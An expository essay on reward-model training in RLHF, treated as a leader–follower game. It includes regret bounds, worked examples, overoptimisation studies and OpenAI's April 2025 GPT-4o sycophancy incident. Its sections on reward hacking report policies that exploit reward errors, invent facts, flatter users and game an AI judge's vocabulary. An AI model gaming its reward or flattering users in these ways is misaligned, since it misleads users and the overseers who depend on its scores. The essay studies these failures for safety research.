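# Reward design as a leader's problem: should reward-model training anticipate how the policy will respond?

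## Reward models, policies and who moves first

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models using people's judgments of the models' output. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's behaviour to raise a numerical reward. Nobody knows how to write that reward as a formula for much of what people ask of a language model, such as a helpful answer or a good summary, but most people can read two answers and say which is better. So a developer collects these comparisons, trains a second model, called the *reward model*, to predict them, and uses its scores as the reward. The language model that learns from the scores is the *policy*, which in reinforcement learning means any rule for choosing what to do.

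The developer first chooses a reward model, usually by how well it predicts the comparisons, and then optimises the policy against it. An economist might be somewhat suspicious of this procedure. An employer who sets a bonus scheme also moves first, and should judge the scheme by what employees do once it is in force, which may have little to do with how well it described their work the year before. By the same reasoning, an RLHF developer would choose the reward model for the behaviour it would produce in the policy.

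### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version of the pipeline that much later work builds on. The team at OpenAI hired 40 contractors to help turn GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. The contractors first wrote sample answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked several outputs per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team optimised the model from the first step against the reward model, using about 31,000 prompts without human labels. The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

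Developers now also train models on rewards that a program computes, for instance by running code against tests. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) note in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that these rewards are also imperfect stand-ins, because a program that checks a mathematical answer typically ignores the steps, and a set of tests is never complete.

The middle step, fitting the reward model, is the one at issue here. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response and $r(x,y)$ for the *learned reward*, the single number that the reward model outputs for the pair. The usual link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Under it, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

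$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points 88%. Training makes the recorded human choices as probable as possible. That comes to minimising the average, over all recorded pairs, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

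where $y_w$ is the response the person preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. A pair that the reward model orders correctly by two points adds 0.13 to the sum, and the same pair with the scores swapped adds 2.13.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a shift depending only on the prompt also leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

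The reward model's training loss is an average over the comparisons in the dataset, so a kind of response that rarely appears there has hardly any effect on the fit. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from models trained by imitation, and only some from models they had already optimised against a reward. What the designer wants, the *true utility* $U(x,y)$, affects training only through these human choices. Nothing directly constrains the scores of responses unlike those in the data, and Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) warn in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that a policy optimised against the scores can amplify their errors instead of averaging them out.

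### Optimising the policy

With $r$ fixed, the developer looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the *base policy*, the model before reward optimisation. The second term is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence is the average, over responses the new policy produces, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under the new policy than under the base policy. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the policy moves away from the base policy. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves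 some variety where the policy might otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

In practice developers approximate the solution with a gradient method, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them and makes the better-scoring ones a little more probable. But the problem also has an exact solution. For a single prompt, set the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities summing to one:

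$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives a constant times $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, and the constant has to be whatever makes the total one:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{base}}(y'\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big).$$

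The result predates RLHF for language models. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's answers, gives the derivation and explains that the solution is unique because the objective is strictly concave for any $\beta$ above zero.

Each response's probability is its base probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled. A one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds between two responses by about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring responses among those the base policy could produce at all.

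### Leaders and followers

In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the other replies. It is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who published his analysis in 1934. The first mover is the *leader*. The *follower* sees the leader's move and makes the optimal choice given that move, called its *best response*. The game requires *commitment*, meaning that the leader's move must stay fixed while the follower responds. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, and lists frozen weights and an immutable reward model as machine learning's version of a credible commitment.

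A leader who can predict the reply can choose a move for its eventual result. If the leader plays $a$ and the follower $b$, with payoffs $u_L$ and $u_F$, the leader's problem is

$$\max_a\; u_L\big(a, b^*(a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad b^*(a) \in \arg\max_b\, u_F(a,b).$$

This is a *bilevel program*, an optimisation problem that contains another one, the follower's, as a constraint. The formula is slightly incomplete because, as Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, the follower may have several best responses and the formula assumes that one has already been selected. *Optimistic tie-breaking* assumes that an indifferent follower picks the response that is best for the leader, and *pessimistic tie-breaking* assumes it picks the worst. A KL penalty makes the best response unique, so ties can arise only without one.

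Much of the theory of reward design concerns followers that make a sequence of choices. The standard model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step, usually with later rewards discounted. A policy assigns each state a distribution over actions, and the best response to a reward is the policy with the highest expected total reward. RLHF, as formulated above, is a very short MDP in which the prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and the episode ends after that action with one score.

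Recent papers describe RLHF as a leader–follower game but disagree on who leads. For Garrido-Merchán, the designer of the reward model leads and the policy optimiser follows. In this account, reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores with responses that nobody wants, is what happens when the follower responds optimally to a badly specified commitment. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, use the same order, and Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, likewise put reward design on the upper level and the policy on the lower. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, make the policy the leader because, in their setting, the reward model retrains on what the policy writes. In other games, both players are language models. The leader in *Stackelberg Learning from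 Human Feedback* (2025) writes a response and the follower refines it. Formenti and colleagues train a follower to look for a reply on which several preference models disagree.

Much of the dispute over whether the reward model or the policy leads can be resolved by asking which one stays fixed while the other changes. In a single pass through the pipeline, the reward model is frozen throughout policy training, so the reward designer leads. The argument that the policy leads is based on repeated retraining. The single pass is the simpler case, and in it the designer can choose what to aim for.

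### Two problems a reward designer could solve

The designer can look for a *fitted reward*, the one that best predicts the human comparisons, without considering how the policy will respond to it. Or the designer can look for an *anticipating reward*, the one for which the policy's best response has the highest true utility.

| | Fitted reward | Anticipating reward |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | $\min_r \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))\big]$ | $\max_r \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_r}\big[U(x,y)\big]$, where $\pi_r$ is the policy's best response to $r$ |
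| Responses that count | Those in the dataset, as often as they occur there | Those that the optimised policy will produce |
| Information needed | Human choices on recorded pairs | True utility of responses that may not exist yet |
| Work to test one candidate $r$ | A pass over the data | Solving the policy's problem |

Wang and colleagues write the anticipating problem in nearly this form, but they replace $U$ with a learned estimate of the user's utility and require $r$ to lie between zero and a bound $B$. This bound limits how far the policy can move from its base.

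If the reward model could match $U$ everywhere and there were no KL penalty, that one reward would solve both problems. (Wang and colleagues show that with a penalty, even the exact utility is in general not the best reward to give the policy.) Real reward models have errors, and the two problems differ in which errors matter. When a reward is fitted to data, an error on a rare response barely increases the loss. When a reward anticipates the policy's response, the importance of an error depends on whether it changes the policy's choice, not on how rare the response was in the old data.

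### An example with three responses

Take one prompt with three possible responses. The base probabilities are also the frequencies in the data.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True utility $U$ | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Base probability | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Reward model 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Reward model 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, we measure fit by mean squared error, the squared difference between $r$ and $U$ averaged over the data. Model 1 is exactly right on A and B and two points too high on C, so its error is 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. Model 2 is right on C and 0.3 too low on both A and B, so its error is 0.99 × 0.3², or about 0.089. Model 1 fits better, with less than half the error of Model 2.

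Without a penalty, the policy's best response to model 1 is to give answer C every time, for a true utility of 0. Its best response to model 2 is to give answer A, for a true utility of 1. Answer C is an *exploitable gap* in model 1, a place where $r$ exceeds $U$ that the policy can reach by optimising $r$. The *regret* under model 1, the true utility lost because the policy optimised $r$ instead of $U$, is 1, the largest possible with these numbers.

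A KL penalty softens this. The closed form gives the following.

| $\beta$ | Share of C under model 1 | Mean $U$ under model 1 | Mean $U$ under model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 0.904 | 0.926 |
| 0.5 | 7.9% | 0.865 | 0.937 |
| 0.2 | 66.6% | 0.321 | 0.961 |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 0.003 | 0.984 |

The base policy has a mean true utility of 0.912. Optimising against model 1 already lowers this mean slightly at $\beta = 1$ and does not raise it at any value of $\beta$. Under model 2, the mean rises steadily as the penalty weakens.

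The example does depend on squared error. Model 2 would have the lower Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on the gaps between rewards. Model 2 has the gap between A and B exactly right and the gaps to C a little too small, whereas model 1 places C above both. But the same problem arises with a different rival to model 1, a reward of 1 for A and 0 for both B and C. This reward badly overstates A's lead over B, and the comparisons in the data are mostly between A and B, with only about 2% of pairs setting C against something else. Suppose the pairs come from independent draws of the base policy and the human choices follow Bradley–Terry with $U$ as the score. The rival's average loss is then about 0.036 above the minimum, against 0.009 for model 1. Model 1 again fits better, even though the rival is the reward whose best response is A.

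The figures in the table also assume that training reaches the optimum. Shang and colleagues studied gradient training of simple policies without a penalty. In their simplest setting, the push on a response equals its current probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the policy's average score. Under model 1 the average at the start is 0.932, so the push on A is 0.60 × 0.068, about 0.041, and the push on C is 0.01 × 1.068, about 0.011. A short run would mostly favour A and do no harm. They prove more generally that wrong rewards on responses below some probability threshold barely affect a training run of given length, though the threshold shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer. This limits the example, but it is also another reason not to judge a reward by its distance from the truth alone, since the same error can be harmless or ruinous depending on the policy and how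 long it trains.

Anticipating the policy's response makes reward-model training harder, as the table of the two problems partly shows. The anticipating problem contains $U$, which nobody can write down, so people have to judge responses that no policy has yet produced. Each candidate reward also needs a policy to go with it. Calculating how a small change in $r$ alters the trained policy requires second derivatives of the policy's objective, which Wang and colleagues consider impractical to obtain for a large language model. An easier alternative is to keep the fitted reward and use a high $\beta$. With model 1, setting $\beta = 1$ kept the loss below 0.01 but produced no gain over the base policy.

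## What happens when a policy optimises a reward that was only fitted to data

A developer who uses a reward fitted only to data is a leader who does not anticipate how the policy will respond. The resulting loss in true utility depends on surprisingly few of the reward model's errors.

### The two errors that matter

Write $U(\pi)$ for the average true utility of a policy's responses and $r(\pi)$ for their average score. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest true utility and $\hat\pi$ the trained policy, which has the highest score, and leave out the KL penalty for now. A bound on the regret takes three steps. Start by adding and subtracting the scores of both policies, which changes nothing:

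$$U(\pi^*)-U(\hat\pi) = \big[U(\pi^*)-r(\pi^*)\big] + \big[r(\pi^*)-r(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[r(\hat\pi)-U(\hat\pi)\big].$$

Next, note that the middle bracket cannot be positive, because no policy scores higher than $\hat\pi$. Dropping it leaves

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \underbrace{U(\pi^*)-r(\pi^*)}_{\text{underestimate at the best policy}} \;+\; \underbrace{r(\hat\pi)-U(\hat\pi)}_{\text{overestimate at the trained policy}}.$$

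Errors on responses that neither policy gives do not affect the bound. But $\hat\pi$ does not exist until someone has chosen $r$ and trained a policy on it, so a validation set of older responses cannot measure the second term.

In the three-response example, the bound works out as follows.

| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | always A | always A |
| Trained policy | always C | always A |
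| Underestimate at the best policy | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| Overestimate at the trained policy | 2 − 0 = 2 | 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 |
| Bound on regret | 2 | 0 |
| Actual regret | 1 | 0 |

The bound is loose for model 1 because C scores a full point higher than A, and the last step dropped the bracketed term containing that difference. For model 2 the two errors cancel, so the bound is zero. The third reward in that example, which gives 1 to A and 0 to both B and C, also has a bound of zero. Its error of 0.8 on B does not affect the bound, even though B makes up 39% of the data.

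The same steps work with a KL penalty if we measure both policies by true utility minus the penalty. The overestimate then depends on how much of the trained policy's output falls in the exploitable gap. Under model 1, the overestimate is twice C's share of that output, so about 0.06 at $\beta = 1$ and 1.99 at $\beta = 0.1$.

### Why a small training error can still mean a large regret

Optimising the policy changes how much each response's error counts. Model 1's average absolute error is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. Training without a penalty makes C 100 times more likely, so the overestimate is 100 × 0.02 = 2, as in the table. In general, the overestimate is at most the average absolute error times the largest factor by which any response became more likely. That factor can be enormous for a language model because it has a vast number of rare responses.

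A reward model can have low error on its data distribution while the policy optimised against it has high regret. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) calls this an *error-regret mismatch*. It proves that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, but also that for any fixed error there are realistic data distributions on which the mismatch can occur. It also shows that similar problems persist when training includes a penalty such as the KL term.

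The example illustrates both parts of this result. When C makes up 1% of the data, no reward with a mean squared error below about 0.0098 can rank C first, so a good enough fit protects the developer. If C made up one response in a million, the threshold would fall to about 0.000001, and a validation set of a few thousand comparisons would almost certainly contain no C responses and so would not reveal the problem.

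Under a KL penalty, the protection from a bad response's rarity grows only logarithmically. The closed form shows that C becomes as likely as A under model 1 when $\beta$ falls to $1/\ln 60$, or 0.24. If C started with a probability of one in a million, this would happen at 0.075. Making C ten thousand times rarer therefore lets the developer weaken the penalty only about threefold. A larger reward error on C would cancel that gain, unless the reward has an upper bound.

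A short distance from the base policy does not guarantee safety either. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a small change can concentrate probability on an exploit that was already common. A policy that always answers C has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the base policy (a nat is the unit when the logarithm is natural), but one that always answers B has a divergence of only 0.9. A policy would therefore have to move much less to exploit a reward that overrated B than one that overrated C.

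### Rewards that no policy can hack

The developer might look for an imperfect reward that is safe to optimise however far the policy goes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other raises the score but lowers the true utility. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

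The robot in that illustration either cleans a room or does not. When policies may randomise, almost no pairs of rewards are unhackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies identically.

Even model 2 fails this test, although its best response has no regret. Always answering B has the same true utility as answering A 80% of the time and C the rest, but model 2 scores B the same as a mixture with A only 71% of the time. It therefore ranks any mixture with A between 71% and 80% of the time above B, although B has higher true utility. With A at 75%, the mixture scores 0.525 against 0.5 for B, while its true utility is 0.75 against 0.8. The published argument for policies that can depend on past steps uses mixtures in the same way.

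Some non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists if the developer considers only a finite list of policies. Considering only policies with nearly optimal scores does not guarantee one. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward is far from certain to cause hacking. Model 2 is an example of the second point.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking more loosely, as occurring when the policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. By this definition, model 1 leads to hacking at every penalty weight tried in the example, and model 2 at none. This is closer to what a developer needs to know, but applying it again requires knowing the true utility of a policy that has not been trained yet.

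### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

The bound does not show how the loss builds up during training. The best-known measurements of this come from OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). To avoid the cost of human judgments, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This *gold* model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, including 10,000 for validation. They trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the other 90,000 pairs, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

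They optimised with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and with *best-of-n*, which draws $n$ answers from the unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats for a thousand answers.

In both cases the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and the gold score set to zero at the start, the fitted curves were

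$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. The whole gain is gone at twice the peak distance in the first formula and at about 2.7 times the peak distance in the second. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from runs with up to 1,000 answers and then found that it predicted runs with up to 60,000.

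Averages over many prompts follow these curves, but single prompts can be erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score among ten was a sponge. Among a hundred answers, it was a tornado, which had a far higher proxy score but a lower gold score than the sponge. Among thirty thousand, it was a pothole, which had a higher gold score than the sponge.

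Larger proxies were more robust to optimisation, and $b$ shrank smoothly as proxy size grew. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss were equally robust, whatever their mix of size and data. This last result counts against the argument that a developer should anticipate the policy, because it suggests that ordinary fit predicted the effects of optimisation fairly well, at least among reward models of one family trained on one kind of data.

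Random error alone cannot explain the fall. Suppose the score is the true utility plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_U^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Choosing a response with a higher score then raises expected true utility by $\sigma_U^2/(\sigma_U^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)$ times the gain in score. Expected utility rises more slowly than the score, but further optimisation never lowers it. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike the training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the data, a reward model may keep giving them higher scores even after extra length has stopped helping.

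### What later measurements confirm and revise

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. For these methods, the curve describes how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one for a simplified model in which true utilities are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy within $K$ nats of its base can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Separately, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which a fraction $p$ are relevant to a given prompt, and even the best of so few draws is unlikely to be far above the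 average. Together these limits give

$$\text{gain in } U \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. In an experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score was roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this fit had an $R^2$ of 0.992, though plain $\log M$ fit almost as well, at 0.990. The square-root formula predicts that going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak score by about 40%. The theory assumes that the choice of pairs used no information about their true utility. It does not cover comparisons collected on the outputs of an optimised policy, and the experiment used neither human labels nor policy training.

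*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) finds that the gold score levels off, whereas Gao and colleagues found that it fell. Wang, Du and colleagues trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters, from the open Qwen and Llama model families, against proxies from both families. Two larger reward models jointly served as the gold standard. After 600 steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in gold score. In terms of the bound, that share is growth in the overestimate at the trained policy. The gold score stopped rising but fell no more than a tenth of a standard deviation below its peak, which they credit to the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues had mostly trained without one, so the two results are compatible.

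The average stayed flat, but the policies' behaviour changed greatly. Wang, Du and colleagues asked the policies 300 factual questions, and also asked about each of 300 things that do not exist, including studies, towns and companies.

| Policy | Correct on factual questions | No answer to factual questions | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reinforcement learning | 41% | 10% | 83% |
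| Qwen trained on the Qwen proxy | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen trained on the Llama proxy | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama before reinforcement learning | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama trained on the Qwen proxy | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama trained on the Llama proxy | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The two proxies each ordered 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly, but policies trained on one made things up, while policies trained on the other explained how to look up an answer without giving it. Accuracy on old comparisons therefore does not determine how the policy will behave. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so even a perfectly accurate reward model can space them so closely that training hardly progresses. More accurate models are still usually harder to hack.

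Wang, Du and colleagues also studied *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a wrong answer that the user has suggested. Both proxies scored sycophantic answers about the same as better ones, although the sycophantic answers' gold scores were 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. The policies did not become noticeably more sycophantic, because agreeing earned them no extra reward. Wang, Du and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy would grow under a reward that favoured agreement.

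### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI may have trained on such a reward. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". On May 2 it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

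According to the longer account, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Users can favour agreeable answers in their ratings, so the new signal had "likely" amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

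Several checks failed to stop the release:

- Offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good.
- A small number of users tried the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not an explicit item in their testing.
- No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time.

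OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good numbers and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test was not fully independent of the new reward signal, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of rating the signal came from. A policy that had learned to earn approval at the user's expense would probably do well on both.

OpenAI changed the rewards before the behaviour appeared and, with access to all the details, considered the change a likely cause. Its account does not isolate that cause, and it called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that the changes "may have played a part". It published no comparison with a model trained without the new signal, no weights and no curves of reward against quality. It also noted that memory can sometimes make sycophancy worse.

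It is also unclear whether the reward mispredicted how users would rate the new model's answers, or predicted their ratings well when those ratings were a poor guide to what was good for them. More data of the same kind would help only in the first case. Experiments with a gold model cannot capture the second case, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own experiments. Someone could have foreseen the problem without solving a bilevel program, by asking what a policy would do to earn more thumbs-up ratings.

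### Can ordinary precautions do the job?

A developer might accept all of this and still see no need to anticipate the policy's response when training the reward model. They could instead keep the fitted reward, add a KL penalty or stop optimisation early, and collect new comparisons once the policy has changed.

Good evidence supports this view. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. The plateau that Wang, Du and colleagues found suggests that an ordinary penalty can prevent most of the decline in average quality.

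In the three-response example, early stopping does better than the penalty. A short run of gradient training against model 1 raises the mean true utility, which no penalty weight did. In Shang and colleagues' simplest setting, each response has its own adjustable parameter. C has a probability of 0.01, and its influence on the first step is proportional to the square of that, 0.0001, while under a weak pull away from the base policy its influence is proportional to 0.01.

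A developer still has to know when to stop training the policy, but doesn't have the gold scores that the experiments used to locate the peaks. The practical substitute is to have people judge the partly trained policy's own answers, which also gives information about the second term of the bound. An average such as KL divergence can be the wrong thing to monitor. The Llama policy that ended up answering 2% of factual questions correctly had a KL penalty throughout training.

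Penalties on the model's output distribution also miss some forms of optimisation unless the developer measures that distribution. Wahi describes a production system in which an edited prompt raised the pass rate on one of an AI judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at finding defects did not change. The edit left the model's weights unchanged, and limiting the edit's size would not have limited its effect on behaviour.

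Fresh data should help more, because it labels the kind of output the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues predicted from their fitted curve that splitting a run of length $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model each time, would add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, especially when each reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far. The gains faded after three rounds for most methods, and some over-optimisation remained after four in every design. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that updates realigned a score-only reward model with the expert's judgments, but the policy over-optimised each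 updated version within 200 steps. Gauthier and colleagues argue that retraining on the policy's own output can even reinforce the errors the policy exploits.

Wang, Du and colleagues tried spot checks during training. For a random share of responses, they replaced the proxy score with the gold score and subtracted a penalty if the proxy score had been much too high. Two AI judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the original model's 66.6% of the time without checks, and about 71% of the time when 5% or 20% of responses were checked. Two common fixes did worse than training without checks. Penalising length gave 60.4%, and taking the lower of two proxies' scores gave 61.4%. Even checking 5% of responses takes about 15,000 gold judgments over a run, which would be a lot of labelling if people had to make them.

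So the ordinary precautions limit the damage, and that may be enough for many purposes. The more effective ones detect problems with the reward only after the policy has responded to it, and doing so takes extra resources. None of these experiments included a reward chosen in advance for the policy it would produce, so they don't show how much better such a reward would do.

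## Committing first in a two-player matrix game

Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates the advantage of commitment with a small game that shows how much a leader can gain by anticipating the follower's reply. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell gives the leader's payoff followed by the follower's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
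| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader should play Up, which scores one point more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and plays Left, so each player gets 1 point.

Now suppose the leader can commit to Down. The follower then gets 0 from Left and 1 from Right, so it plays Right and the leader gets 2. Playing Down loses the leader a point, but moving the follower to Right gains it two. A promise to play Down would not be enough, because once the follower had settled on Right, the leader would gain a point by switching to Up. A follower who foresaw this would stay with Left.

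The leader can do better still by committing to a probability. Say the leader plays Up with probability $p$, and the follower knows $p$ but not which row the leader will play. The follower's expected payoff is then $p$ from Left and $1-p$ from Right. The leader's expected payoff is $p$ if the follower plays Left and $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$ if it plays Right.

| Probability of Up | Follower's payoff from Left | Follower's payoff from Right | Reply | Leader's payoff |
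|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Right | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Right | 2.4 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 | Right | 2.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | either | 2.5 or 0.5 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | Left | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Left | 1 |

The leader wants to play Up as often as possible without making the follower switch to Left. Mixing Up and Down in this way works only if the follower has to choose a column before seeing the row. If the leader tossed a coin and then showed the result, the follower would answer Up with Left and Down with Right, and the leader would average 1.5, less than it would get by committing to Down.

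### What committing is worth

A leader who can commit to probabilities over its actions never does worse by moving first, at least if the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. In any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, neither player gains by deviating alone. If the leader commits to its equilibrium strategy, the follower's equilibrium strategy is still a best response, so the leader gets at least the equilibrium payoff. Some other commitment may give it a higher payoff.

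Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, extend this to games with ties, where a leader may have a range of possible equilibrium payoffs. They prove that this range is at least as favourable as the range without commitment, and as the range from correlated equilibria, in which the players act on private signals that may be related. Most of their conclusions fail with three or more players.

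Committing to a single action can hurt, though. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who commits to Rock will lose to Paper. Committing to play each option a third of the time neither helps nor hurts, and the same is true of the best commitment in any zero-sum game.

The leader's gain from committing first may lower the follower's payoff. In the example, the follower gets 1 in simultaneous play or when the leader commits to Down, but only 0.5 when the leader commits to the 50–50 mix.

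### Ties at the best commitment

A *strong Stackelberg equilibrium* pairs the leader's best commitment with the follower's reply under optimistic tie-breaking, and a *weak Stackelberg equilibrium* does so under pessimistic tie-breaking. Write $\sigma$ for the leader's probabilities over its actions and $BR(\sigma)$ for the follower's best responses. The payoffs that the leader can aim for are

$$\text{strong: } \max_{\sigma}\max_{b\in BR(\sigma)} u_L(\sigma,b), \qquad \text{weak: } \sup_{\sigma}\min_{b\in BR(\sigma)} u_L(\sigma,b).$$

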